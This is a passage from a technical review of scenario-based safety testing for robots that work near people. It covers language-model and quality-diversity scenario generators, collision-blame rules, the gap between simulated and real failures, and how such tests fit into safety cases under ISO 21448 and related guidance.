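The agents' tests executed up to 92% of the robot's code in the table task and 86% in the flat, at least as much as the other methods' tests. Random tests never reached the point where the robot hands a table leg to someone who has asked for four, because that takes a long series of correct steps. Reaching such situations is an advantage of giving simulated people goals. The agents were also quicker to build than the formal models.

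The evidence that simulated people find more failures is weaker. They exposed violations of one more requirement than model checking did, but in only 2 of 160 tests, which could easily be luck. Random actions were far better at exposing violations of the safety rule about closing the robot's hand, perhaps because a sensible person seldom has a hand in the gripper at the wrong moment. In the flat, all three methods exposed violations of all four requirements, and model checking did so most often.

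The generator found scenarios in which the robot hit the dog, a dangerous event that none of those four requirements explicitly prohibited. When this happened, the robot fell over and could not get up, so the collision appeared in the results as an undelivered meal or a robot that had stopped moving.

The simulated people in these tests also could not react to the robot, because Araiza-Illan and colleagues computed every sequence before the run. A person due to reach for a leg did so whatever the robot was doing. The researchers planned to make later agents respond during the run.

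### The PAL Robotics study

Wu and colleagues used a vision language model, which takes both images and text, to decide what people in a warehouse would do. The robot was a simulated TIAGo OMNI Base, a flat logistics robot that can drive in any direction and scans all round with two LiDARs. It used Nav2. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the system works as follows:

1. An engineer labels the areas in a picture of the warehouse from above and lays a grid over it, so that a name such as "E15" identifies a point on the floor. The model describes the layout, and a person checks the description.
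2. The model receives the robot's route and one requirement, and writes a scenario in words that should make the robot violate the requirement.
3. It gives each of two people a task that fits the scenario, then turns each task into a path of grid points.
4. It checks whether the tasks match the scenario and whether the people can walk the paths, and corrects any problems.
5. HuNavSim moves the people along their paths while the robot drives its route.
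6. The model receives the results and rewrites the people's tasks and paths, up to four times for each scenario.
7. For the next scenario, it also receives a memory of all the earlier ones, with their best versions and scores, and has to write something different.

PAL Robotics supplied three requirements: the robot must keep a safe distance from other objects, remain stable, and finish its task in a reasonable time. The study uses three fitness functions: the average distance to the nearest object, the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and the time to reach the goal. It has no strict pass/fail rule because none of the requirements contains a number.

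The five routes covered the whole warehouse. Route 1 ran mostly through open floor, route 3 passed very close to boxes, and route 5 was a straight line. For every route and requirement, the system wrote ten scenarios with five versions each, for a total of 750 versions. The baseline used the same language model without feedback or memory. Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiment because it had done significantly worse in a pilot.

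The table gives the results for the collision requirement, with the baseline first and the full system second. Movement diversity measures how much the paths of the robot and the people differ from one scenario to the next.

| Route | Average distance (m) | Robot-caused collisions | Movement diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 → 0.67 | 0.2 → 3.7 | 60.4 → 41.4 |
| 2 | 3.72 → 0.81 | 0.1 → 1.9 | 70.5 → 40.0 |
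| 3 | 1.95 → 0.39 | 0.7 → 8.0 | 55.7 → 27.0 |
| 4 | 3.43 → 1.43 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 56.5 → 51.4 |
| 5 | 3.23 → 1.50 | 3.5 → 5.3 | 69.6 → 51.2 |

Feedback and memory clearly helped the model bring people close to the robot, and collisions increased substantially on four routes. The effect on the other requirements was smaller. Jerk rose on four of the five routes. The robot took longer on all five, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 seconds on journeys of 20 to 33 seconds, and a robot may reasonably take two seconds longer to let someone pass.

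Some of the improvement may come from selection, because the full system keeps the best of five versions of each scenario, while a generator without feedback has no results to choose by. A baseline that wrote five unrelated versions and kept the one with the smallest distance would also look better. Comparing the full system with that baseline would show how much the model gains from reading the results.

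The full system produced more collisions than the baseline, but with some loss of variety. Its written descriptions were more varied than the baseline's for every route and requirement, but its movements were more varied in only 7 of 15 cases, and in none of the five for collision avoidance. One scenario may be about sorting packages and another about checking a shelf, yet in both a person walks into the same stretch of the robot's route. An engineer who judged the tests' variety by reading the descriptions would therefore overestimate it. Wu and colleagues report that the guided search covered fewer rare but potentially critical cases, some of which the unguided version revealed, and they suggest combining the two.

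### Near misses that an average hides

The average distance to the nearest person is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a robot stays 3 m from the nearest person for 19 seconds and 0.1 m away for one second. Its average is (19 × 3 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 20 = 2.86 m. A robot that always stays 1.5 m away scores as more dangerous, although it never comes close to anyone. With the ordinary planner in the HuNavSim experiment, the robot averaged 6.36 m from the nearest person but came as close as 0.40 m.

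This weakness shows in the PAL results. On route 4, the average distance fell by more than half while collisions hardly changed. On route 5, searching for delays produced more robot-caused collisions (5.8) than searching for closeness did (5.3). Wu and colleagues also ran each of the best- and worst-scoring scenarios 30 times. For the collision requirement, a random run of a best-scoring scenario had more robot-caused collisions than a random run of a worst-scoring one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be 50% if the score were unrelated to collisions.

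The formula for jerk, as printed, lets increases in acceleration cancel decreases. It adds up the changes in acceleration between time steps and divides by the length of the run, so only the difference between the first and last accelerations counts, and a robot that lurched all the way could score zero. The software probably adds up the sizes of the changes instead, since the printed formula could hardly have produced the published values. On route 4, the full system scored 2.7 m/s³. To get that score from the printed formula over a run of about 24 seconds, the robot's acceleration would have to change by about 65 m/s² between start and finish, more than six times the acceleration of gravity.

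Journeys on route 3 took about 22 seconds, so an average of eight collisions per run suggests that the software counted one prolonged contact several times. The count had a standard deviation of 5.6 across repeated runs of the best-scoring scenarios for the collision requirement, so a few runs may account for much of the average. The share of runs with at least one collision would be easier to interpret than the average count.

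The PAL study is good evidence that a language model with feedback can find situations in which this robot runs into people. Because the study searched for failures, its counts can't be used to estimate how often the robot would run into people in a warehouse.

### Searching through human mistakes

Researchers who study industrial robot arms have searched for dangerous human behaviour more systematically. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger used an optimisation algorithm to make a simulated worker behave in high-risk ways (*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, 2020). They later considered which mistakes are worth simulating (*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, 2021).

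In one example, a worker supplies parts to a robot arm, and a mobile robot carries the finished parts away. In the normal cycle, the worker walks to a store, picks up a part, waits for the mobile robot to clear the area, walks back, puts the part down and waits again. These six steps use four kinds of action, so there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible six-step sequences. Each sequence can vary in walking speed and in the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. With five values for each of these three parameters, there are 4,096 × 125 = 512,000 possible behaviours.

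Huck and colleagues reduce this number in two steps. First, they reject sequences that are physically impossible, such as putting down a part before picking one up. Then they prioritise sequences that are only a few errors away from the normal one, because they expect very erratic behaviour to be rare. An error is an added, missing or wrong action, or two neighbouring actions in the wrong order.

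The search then looks for the riskiest way to carry out each sequence. At any moment, the risk is zero if the robot is moving more slowly than a set limit, typically 0.25 m/s. Above that speed, the risk is exp(−d), where d is the distance to the worker in metres. On contact, it is 1 plus the collision force divided by the permitted force for that part of the body. A run's score is the highest risk reached during the run. If the robot is above the speed limit, the earlier run with a near miss at 0.1 m scores 0.90 and the one that stayed at 1.5 m scores 0.22, so this measure correctly ranks the near miss as riskier.

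The speed limit also means the robot is not blamed if a worker walks into a stationary arm, as in the York simulations, because the risk score is zero.

Counting errors works well if a person has a normal sequence of actions to depart from. It would suit a warehouse picker who follows the same steps all day, but it is harder to apply to a shopper, who has no prescribed order of actions and can turn round at any moment without making a mistake.

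### Keeping the worst case of every kind

Searching for the worst possible simulated human may not be useful, because the search easily finds extreme behaviour that is unlikely to occur. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) gives the example of a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way when guiding a robotic arm.

Quality-diversity search looks for the worst scenario of each kind. The engineer chooses two or more properties of a scenario and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell holds the worst scenario found so far with those properties. In the joystick task, one property was how far the person's movements departed from the ideal, and the other was the distance between the two objects they might be reaching for. The finished grid shows how badly the robot can do with a careful person as well as with a clumsy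 one.

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied this search to the joystick task and to a packing task. In the packing task, a person sticks labels on three packages while a robotic arm stamps them. The arm has to guess which package the person is reaching for and go to another. In one scenario the search found, two packages stood behind the robot and one in front. The arm moved towards the front package just as the person reached for it.

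One packing run can take minutes to simulate, so Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the outcome. The search tries candidate scenarios on the network first and sends only the promising ones to the simulator, whose results are used to improve the network's predictions. They compared two versions of this method with random search and two established quality-diversity algorithms. They tested each algorithm on the joystick task and on two versions of the packing task that used different properties to define the grid, with 10,000 simulator runs per trial.

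Each algorithm's score was the sum of the difficulty of the hardest scenario in every cell, so an algorithm scored well by filling many cells with hard scenarios. Both new versions beat random search in all three tests. They beat an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, in two tests and did about as well in the third.

More usefully for a safety engineer, the new method found failures in the joystick task even when the person's movements were nearly perfect and the objects were far apart. Nobody could blame those failures on the user. MAP-Elites found none under those conditions, so an engineer with only its grid would not have known about them.

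The failures in this study are delays, because the fitness function was the time taken to finish. The main packing experiments varied only the positions of the packages and kept the model of the person fixed, but Bhatt and colleagues varied the person's speed and rationality in a further experiment. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) recommends including the robot's confidence in a wrong guess about the person's goal as a dimension of the grid. The grid then separates failures in which the robot guessed the goal wrongly from those in which it guessed correctly and still performed badly.

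No study here applies quality-diversity search to a robot driving among people, but the method would be easy to adapt. For the warehouse cart, one axis of the grid could measure how abruptly a person changes course, and the other how late the cart's scanner can first detect them.

### How badly may a simulated person behave?

Tests can be misleading if simulated people may do anything, because they can always cause a collision, for example by running at the robot from behind. Making them always polite can also mislead, because they then avoid collisions that the controller would have caused. Researchers disagree about how much to restrict their behavior.

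In the HuNavSim experiments, the ordinary planner had a clean record partly because the simulated people were polite. In another scenario, a threatening person kept blocking the robot's way. The planner with the most elaborate rules for respecting people came within 0.15 m of this person, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 m for the others, so it ranked worst on distance alone. But it had also spent more time almost at a standstill, probably while the person walked right up to it.

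Simulations should still include people who deliberately disturb the robot. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed with real people, includes a scenario in which someone chases and disturbs the robot out of curiosity, as children do in shops. The robot cannot always prevent contact with such a person, but it can be moving slowly when contact happens, so its speed at contact is a reasonable thing to test.

A sensible middle course is to simulate a person who neither attacks the robot nor makes way for it. *SidewalkBench* (2026) tests camera-guided robots on simulated pavements, where some pedestrians keep walking and the robot has to yield. On average, the tested navigation models succeeded in 17.3% of runs when the pedestrian came from the front, 19.4% from the side and 43.2% from behind. These failures are hard to excuse because people walk like this every day while looking at their phones.

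The other studies restrict simulated people in different ways. HuNavSim gives them a fixed list of reactions. Huck and colleagues count their errors, and adaptive stress testing subtracts points for unusual movement. Wu and colleagues rely on the language model's common sense and have the same model check its own output. They call the resulting behaviour realistic but did not measure its realism, and their fitness functions do not penalise a worker for loitering in the robot's path. Counting errors and subtracting points are the most informative approaches because they quantify the behaviour, so an engineer can see whether a collision required one small lapse or a series of bizarre ones.

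### Who caused the collision?

Even with limits on behaviour, a test needs a rule for deciding whether a particular collision counts against the controller. The simplest rule is to check who ran into whom. HuNavSim uses positions, directions and speeds to count robots hitting people separately from people hitting robots. Wu and colleagues report the first count. But under this rule, a collision also counts against the controller when someone steps out 10 cm in front of a moving cart.

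Another option is to subtract unavoidable collisions from the total. The documentation page *evaluation metrics*, for a navigation benchmark, describes software that counts collisions with people and deducts the number calculated in advance as unavoidable. This can hide a fault. If one collision had been calculated as unavoidable and the robot avoided it by swerving into somebody else, the adjusted count is zero.

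*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) divides responsibility for a conflict between those involved, even if no collision follows. At each moment, the method predicts how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their speed and direction, then determines whose actions make the conflict worse and whose ease it. Suppose a cart and a person are each 3 m from the point where their paths cross, both moving at 1 m/s. Their predicted closest distance is zero. If the person slows to 0.5 m/s, it rises to 1.34 m, and the person has resolved the conflict alone. A collision count would not penalize the cart, but this method shows that the cart did nothing to help. It is therefore well suited to tests in which simulated people politely give way to the robot.

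A stricter test checks whether a better controller could have avoided the collision, as AIProbe does with its independent planner. The result depends on when the better controller takes over. If it takes over when the person steps out from behind the shelf 1.0 m ahead of the cart, it cannot stop in time either, so the test excuses the cart. If it takes over 3 m before the end of the shelf, it can slow down early enough to stop, so the collision is the cart's fault. A fair comparison has to begin before the person comes into view, because a later start would excuse the cart for not slowing down before the end of the shelf, which is the weakness the engineers needed to fix.

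## Do failures in simulation match failures of real robots?

All these ways of assigning blame depend on the assumption that the collision would also have happened in the warehouse. Engineers call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world the sim-to-real gap, and it can lead to two opposite errors.

A simulation can report a false failure if its cart brakes at 0.8 m/s² while the real one manages 1.0 m/s². When a person appears 1.2 m ahead, the simulated cart hits them, but the real cart would stop 12 cm short. Even if the braking matches, the simulation can miss a failure because of how it models the scanner. Suppose the simulated scanner detects everybody equally well, while the real one gets almost no reflection from very dark trousers until the person is 0.9 m away. If someone in such trousers steps out 2.5 m ahead and stands still, the simulated cart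 stops with 1.42 m to spare, but the real cart reacts too late and hits them at 0.6 m/s.

Missed failures weaken a safety claim more than false failures do. An engineer can expose a false failure by repeating the scenario with the real cart and a dummy. A missed failure looks like any other pass, so the engineer has no reason to recheck it, and repeating the run in the same simulator produces another pass. The 3,000 clean runs that would support a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 are therefore evidence only about collisions that the simulator can produce. If the real scanner detects the person too late to avoid a collision in one encounter in 200, the real collision rate is at least five times that bound.

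Engineers who only want faults to fix can tolerate a simulator that misses some, because the faults it does expose are still worth fixing.

### Thirty-three bugs from one robot

*Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues, 2017) is an early attempt to find out how much a simple simulator can reveal. The researchers studied the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain at the French laboratory LAAS. They extracted 33 bugs from the software's commits (developers' records of each change) and analysed what triggered each bug and how it affected the robot.

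Only one of the 33 needed a high-fidelity simulator. It involved mechanical vibration, which the researchers' simulator did not model. By this analysis, a simulator with simplified physics could reveal the other 32 (97% of the total).

That figure is encouraging for anyone looking for bugs, but the researchers' method of collecting them probably favours simulation. A commit history contains only problems that developers noticed and solved by changing code. It leaves out failures that nobody noticed and those that engineers solved by changing hardware, such as fitting a stronger motor. All 33 bugs were also coding mistakes. A learned policy has no faulty line to correct, so many of its weaknesses would never appear in a commit history.

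The 97% also measures what a simulator can show once it contains the right situation. The researchers knew from each bug's fix what triggered it. A scenario generator has to find the trigger without that knowledge, and the pass/fail rule then has to detect the effect.

### The same software in virtual and real fields

Some of the same researchers later compared simulation with field tests directly in *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020), using Oz, a weeding robot made by the French company Naïo. Oz follows rows of vegetables with a LiDAR, uses a camera to recognise the red stakes at the row ends, and makes a U-turn into the next row. The researchers randomly generated 80 virtual fields with different rows to weed, bumps in the ground and irregularities in the planting. They ran the simulation five times on each field, which took about 24 hours in all.

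The robot failed in 192 of the 400 runs (48%), although Naïo had found the software ready for field testing after brief checks. The most common failure was a collision with a plant or a stake, which happened in 142 runs.

Naïo was also testing the real robot. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 failures in the field over five half-day sessions, each with only an hour or two of actual testing. The virtual and real fields were different, so the researchers and the company compared the causes of the failures instead of matching individual runs.

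| Issue | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns that leave the robot badly placed for the next row | Found | Found |
| Wrong guesses about direction after losing sight of the row | Found | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after the researchers added a check |
| U-turns that take more space than allowed | Missed | Found |
| One red stake mistaken for two | Found | Missed |
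| Skidding, with errors in the estimated position | Found | Missed |
| Late stops after an error | – | False failure, from the simulation scripts |
| Excessive speed downhill | – | False failure, from the simplified physics |

One further issue, in which the robot seemed not to notice the end of a row, remained undiagnosed.

LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* describes a good match with most of the failures observed in the field. This is fair when counting individual failures, since the issues that the simulation missed account for only three of the 23. The match looks weaker by cause, because the simulation missed two of the five causes that the field tests found. The numbers are small, but two in five is much worse than the one in 33 from the commit history. Both missed causes involve the robot's physical contact with its surroundings or its view of them. The simulated wheels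 did not skid realistically, and the simulated stakes stood out too clearly against a plain background.

Field tests aren't a perfect standard either. The operators judged the U-turns by eye and reported no overshoot. In simulation, the centre of the robot crossed the permitted limit by a centimetre or two, so its body stuck out by tens of centimetres. Naïo confirmed the problem and solved it by narrowing the conditions of use to allow more space for turning, but it rebuilt the rest of the U-turn function from scratch.

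The poor alignment shows that a failure can go unnoticed even when the simulator reproduces it. The simulated robot was already leaving the first few metres of some rows unweeded, but the researchers had switched off the check on its distance from the vegetables. They detected the problem when they added a modified check.

False failures can also lead testers to miss real ones. The simulated robot went too fast downhill, so the researchers turned off the speed check to get rid of the false violations, and after that no test could have exposed a real speeding fault. Speed largely determines how badly a collision hurts, so for a robot that works near people, it would be safer to correct the simulated physics and keep the check.

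### Why the same scenario ends differently

A simulator's results can also vary between runs even when the field and the mission stay the same. Of the 80 virtual fields, the robot passed all five runs in 32, failed all five in 25, and passed some runs but failed others in 23.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because simulators add random noise to the sensor readings, and some comes from timing. As Chur and colleagues describe, robot software consists of many components that run in parallel and exchange messages at different rates. On an ordinary computer, a laser reading may reach the planner slightly before a speed command in one run and slightly after it in the next. The controller then reacts a moment earlier or later, which can change the outcome when the robot is close to an obstacle.

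Running each field only once would have revealed failures in about 38 of the 48 fields that failed at least once in five runs. A scenario that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 96% chance in 14. Five passes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%, so some of the 32 fields with no failures may also be able to cause them.

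Repeating a simulated test can show that a failure is intermittent, but not whether the real robot would fail too. The late stops in the table occurred in 14 runs, while the robot stopped correctly 75 times after the same kinds of error. The LAAS researchers reasonably suspected a timing fault in the robot's software, because timing faults are often intermittent. The cause was actually in the scripts that ran the simulation, and field testers never saw the real robot stop late.

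Failure rates in simulation don't carry over to the real robot. The real robot's behaviour also varies between runs, but partly for different reasons, such as a worn wheel or a patch of sunlight. A scenario that fails in 20% of simulated runs might fail in 2% or 60% of real ones.

### Rebuilding a real flight

Basing simulated tests on a real robot's journey is one way to keep them realistic. Before Surrealist searches for failures, it can rebuild a real journey in the simulator from its log. MazraehKhatiri tested this with a drone that had flown around a cargo container in an otherwise empty car park. Surrealist placed an obstacle in the simulator, then changed its size, position and angle until the simulated drone's path resembled the recorded one. Surrealist uses the same search to move boxes closer to a robot, but here the fitness function rewards similarity to the log.

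He measured similarity with dynamic time warping and the Fréchet distance. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of two paths, allowing for differences in speed, and adds up the distances within each pair. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a walker follow one path and a dog follow the other, if neither turns back. The search ran ten times from each of two starting obstacles, and the table gives the averages.

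| Starting obstacle | Time-warping distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 383.5 → 63.2 | 6.87 m → 1.14 m |
| Second | 116.1 → 59.1 | 2.25 m → 1.05 m |

To interpret these figures, MazraehKhatiri also measured how much simulated flights differ from each other. Two runs of an identical scenario differed by about 58.5 on the time-warping measure. The rebuilt flights were almost as close to the real one as two such runs are to each other, so the search could hardly have done better in this simulator. Each search took about three hours to reach its best result.

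This is good evidence that a log contains enough information to rebuild a flight, but it comes from one flight around one obstacle. The ten searches also ended with different obstacles that produced similar paths. One search had moved the obstacle 2 m, turned it by 30° and made it 2.8 m taller. An obstacle of the wrong shape can apparently compensate for differences between the simulated drone and the real one. If so, the simulator might still predict the wrong path once the search moves that obstacle.

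The remaining difference of about a metre is also large compared with the safety margin, since MazraehKhatiri counts a flight as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. For the warehouse cart, a few centimetres separate a safe stop from a collision, so a simulator with an error of a metre could not locate the boundary between them.

Surrealist's search for drone crashes started from a different scenario, which existed only in the simulator. The close match with the real flight therefore doesn't show whether a real drone would crash in the layouts where the search found crashes. Testers could find out by rebuilding one real flight in the simulator, predicting the drone's path around a container in a new position, and then flying a real drone in the same layout.

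### A real robot among real people

None of these comparisons involved people. *RESONATE* does, in a laboratory area of 4 by 5 m. Its researchers tested eight controller configurations on a small wheeled robot limited to 0.6 m/s. Six were variants of two standard planners, with and without extra rules for people, and two were models of crowd motion that drove the robot directly. Each configuration went through eight scenarios five times, making 320 physical runs:

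- A person passes the robot in a hallway, or walks ahead of it in the same direction.
- Two or three people cross its path, in three different arrangements.
- The robot turns into a narrow passage as somebody comes out.
- It crosses a room in which one person stands still and two others walk past.
- A curious person follows its movements and keeps blocking its way.

The robot reached its goal in 278 of 320 runs. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts, eight were collisions with the surroundings, seven were collisions with a person, and three were breakdowns of the navigation software. About 2% of runs therefore involved a collision with a person, in scenarios the researchers chose and with some controllers that performed poorly.

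The robot succeeded in 37 of the 40 runs with the curious person, compared with 27 of 40 in the narrow turn. The comparison is a little unfair because the curious person had instructions to stay about 50 cm away. One very cautious controller failed the turn four times out of five because it stopped in the corner just as the pedestrian appeared.

The most reliable configuration, an ordinary planner with a costmap that penalized paths in front of people, succeeded in all 40 of its runs. Even if those runs were independent and typical of real use, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7%. Physical tests with people are too slow to show that failures are rare.

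Thirty volunteers also rated the runs on a five-point scale, and their ratings did not always match the outcomes. In the hallway, one planner completed all five passing runs, but the people it passed gave it an average of 1.4 for safety. Another planner that also completed all five scored 4.0. A simulation in which people never report discomfort would not have shown this difference. Each run involved only one person, so these averages come from very few ratings, and the researchers treat most differences between controllers as tendencies.

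*RESONATE* used only physical runs, so it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. Its setup also removed the real-world difficulty of locating people. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the robot and on frames that the participants wore around their necks, and gave the navigation software everybody's position to within millimetres, so the cart's problem with dark trousers could not have arisen in the same way. The participants were 20 to 40 years old, and most had some familiarity with robots. The researchers have released the recorded paths and the software, so someone could recreate the eight scenarios in a simulator such as HuNavSim and compare the outcomes.

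Two of the study's side findings bear on the gap between simulation and real robots. The researchers had planned to include controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those trained to respect people generalised so poorly to the real world that navigation usually got worse. Another popular learned controller could issue only one command every two seconds on the robot's onboard computer, while the other methods issued 20 per second. At 0.6 m/s, the robot would have travelled 1.2 m between commands. A simulator that pauses until the controller finishes calculating would hide this problem.

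The crowd models also did worse on the real robot than the researchers expected. ORCA, a common model for moving simulated crowds, completed three of five passing runs and one of five narrow turns. This agrees with *From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, in which researchers examined three crowd-simulation methods as possible robot controllers. The methods depend on two assumptions that do not hold for a real robot. When the researchers relaxed those assumptions, all three methods showed safety problems that would lead to collisions.

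### Could a generator have produced the failures seen in the field?

Most published work provides little evidence about real use. Among the papers that Chur and colleagues classified under test environments, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with the real world.

Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger followed the start-up Kelo through ten months of field tests on a disinfection robot, and give a detailed account in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*. The robot carries six ultraviolet lamps that can injure people nearby, so it has cameras on all sides that detect people and switch the lamps off. A scenario generator for this robot would need a pass/fail rule based on ultraviolet exposure, because the robot could harm someone without touching them.

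Two or three times a week, Kelo's engineers held informal sessions in real buildings, where a developer looked for ways to break the robot. When a feature had matured, they ran it full-time for about a week. Ortega and colleagues found that the informal sessions exposed defects caused by the variety of real surroundings, including edge cases that the company's risk analysis could have missed. The engineers added useful cases from them to the longer tests.

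Some of those cases would be easy to add to a generator. Kelo's tests of person detection already varied whether a desk or a wall hid part of the person, whether the person moved, and whether the robot moved. But an engineer has to record a field failure before anyone can turn it into a parameter. Kelo had built a tool to link test runs with requirements and risks, but its small team used it only occasionally because filling it in took too long.

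A failure in the field may also depend on something the simulator doesn't model, which no parameter can represent until the simulator is changed. In July 2024, a German university team tested a farm robot in a real field for the first time. According to OVGU's *Aim-FarmRob First Field Test* (2024), the software worked as the simulation had predicted, but turning on the uneven ground took more force than the steering motors could deliver. A scenario generator could easily have made the simulated ground rougher, but that would have exposed the fault only if the simulated motors had the same limit as the real ones.

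The table asks the same question of the other failures with a known trigger.

| Problem on the real robot | Trigger | What a generated test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Oz loses its direction along a row | Many missing plants in succession | A wider range: the generator left gaps of only two or three plants |
| Oz stops because it sees one stake as two | Artefacts in the camera image | Simulated images with realistic disturbances |
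| Oz stops outside the field | Skidding wheels | A better model of the contact between wheel and ground |
| A learned controller reacts too slowly in *RESONATE* | The robot's limited onboard computer | A simulator that keeps moving while the controller calculates |

Only the missing plants could have been added through the existing generator, and an engineer could have widened its range to include them in minutes. The other three needed a change to the simulator, and someone first had to know that the change was necessary. When a robot hits a person, it is also fair to ask whether a generator could have reproduced the trigger. A generator could have varied the distance at which the person stepped out, but varying the fabric of their trousers would have had no effect unless the simulated laser responded to fabric.

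Companies with robots in the field tend to stress such surprises. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) presents the farm-robot maker Burro's own account of eight years of deployment data. It mentions sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments as conditions that no simulation predicted. The account illustrates what a simulator may leave out, but it is not independent evidence of how often such omissions lead to failures. Khatiri and colleagues recorded a similar concern at ANYbotics, a wish for more realistic sensor noise.

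Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality for their own robot by repeating some of the generated scenarios physically, with dummies in place of people. They need to repeat a random sample of the scenarios that the robot passed in simulation as well as some that it failed, because repeating only the failures cannot reveal any that the simulation missed. If the robot passes all 60 scenarios in a random sample of simulated passes, the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the simulated passes would fail on the real floor. That bound is far too loose to show that collisions are rare, and it holds only for the floor, lighting and dummies they used.

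## What generated tests count for in a safety case

A maker whose cart has passed 60 physical repeats still has to explain why the cart should be allowed to work among people. Engineers call this explanation a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and place. It starts from a claim, such as "the cart does not hit people at shelf ends". The engineers break that claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a table of measured stopping distances. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence and the narrower claims to the original claim. A reviewer can accept the stopping distances and still reject the argument, for example because the engineers measured them with an empty cart.

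Hodge and colleagues drew part of a safety case for the simulated robot in their circular room. They used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

### The York diagram

The top claim is that the robot demonstrably meets its requirement to avoid collisions with infrastructure, which here means walls and obstacles. People do not appear in it, so a robot that works near people would need a separate branch for them. Below the top claim are three claims about checking the navigation, then six about generating and evaluating scenarios, and finally eight items of evidence. The generator and its analysis supply four of the eight:

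- the measurements from each scenario, such as successes, timeouts and collisions
- a log of the failures and collisions in simulation
- a list of the edge cases that testing has moved from unknown unsafe to known unsafe
- the hazard discovery report, which links layouts to triggering conditions and unsafe behaviour

Two more items are the scenarios and a traceability matrix, which links requirements to tests. Together, these items are good evidence that the engineers looked for weaknesses, found some and recorded them in a form that others can rerun.

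The same evidence counts against the top claim. The underlying requirement is zero collisions, but the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs of a single scenario. Elsewhere, Hodge and colleagues describe the goal as making the risk of collision "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than the safety benefit. A single collision disproves the zero-collision claim but not this one. To support this weaker claim, engineers would need to know what other protective measures would cost and how badly a collision could hurt someone, and a scenario generator produces neither figure. Hodge and colleagues use the diagram to decide what to do next, such as training the controller further or adding a safety monitor, which is sensible while the safety case's main claim is still unproven.

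They also give a formula for deciding whether a scenario θ contains a triggering condition:

TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 at any time t during the run, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the safety margin. If the cart has to stay at least 0.3 m away from people, g is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.3 m. When a person appears 1.2 m ahead and stands still, the cart stops 0.12 m away, so g falls to −0.18 m and TC is 1. When the person appears 2.5 m ahead, g never falls below 1.12 m and TC is 0.

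Hodge and colleagues label a scenario "known safe" if its value is 0. That label is too generous for a robot that behaves differently from run to run, because 50 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. "No failure in 50 runs" would be more accurate.

The cart's makers would need to support several other claims to conclude "acceptably safe" from "found and recorded", and generated tests can supply only part of the evidence.

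| Claim about the cart | What generated tests supply | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers looked for danger throughout the operating domain | Scenarios, generator settings, coverage by a stated measure | A hazard analysis that supports the choice of parameters |
| They dealt with every failure they found | The failure report and reruns with the new controller | A diagnosis of each cause |
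| The simulator is realistic enough | Predictions to check | Physical repeats, including repeats of simulated passes |
| The remaining collisions are rare and mild enough | A failure rate, if the scenarios come from a known distribution | Counts of real encounters, injury data and a limit on acceptable risk |

The last claim is the hardest to support because it includes a limit on acceptable risk. That limit is a judgement about how much danger people in the warehouse may be exposed to, and running more simulations cannot determine it.

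### Guidance borrowed from cars

The York diagram draws on ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that divides scenarios into known and unknown, safe and unsafe. It also draws on ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. As Hodge and colleagues read ISO 21448, five of its clauses bear on scenario testing:

| Clause | What it requires | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
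| 7 | Identify weaknesses and their triggering conditions | Discover that the cart passes shelf ends too fast |
| 8 | Reduce the remaining risk | Slow the cart to 0.6 m/s there |
| 9 | Plan the verification | Decide which scenarios to run and how often |
| 10 | Verify the system in known scenarios | Rerun the collision at 1.0 m |
| 11 | Validate it in unknown scenarios | Search for situations that nobody has listed |

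A scenario generator helps most with clauses 7 and 11 of the standard. Hodge and colleagues list simulation and randomised scenarios among the methods for clause 11, so on their reading simulation counts as evidence. But makers must also show that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, and they cannot do so with a list of discovered failures.

According to one account, ISO/PAS 8800 requires makers to generate synthetic edge cases to expose gaps in the training data and the model, inconsistent behaviour, and the limits of what the model has learned to handle. The specification recommends simulation but does not prescribe a method, so makers must justify their choice of generator.

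SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is an eight-stage method from the University of York that is not limited to vehicles. Scenario generation contributes to three of its stages: finding dangerous interactions with the surroundings (stage 2), testing at the boundaries of the operating domain (stage 7) and verifying the system's behaviour (stage 8). SACE encourages simulation and the use of scenario coverage, but Hodge and colleagues, who also work at York, say it gives little guidance on how to do this.

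Robot makers can borrow all of these methods, but following a car standard does not show that a warehouse cart complies with machinery law.

### The rules for robots

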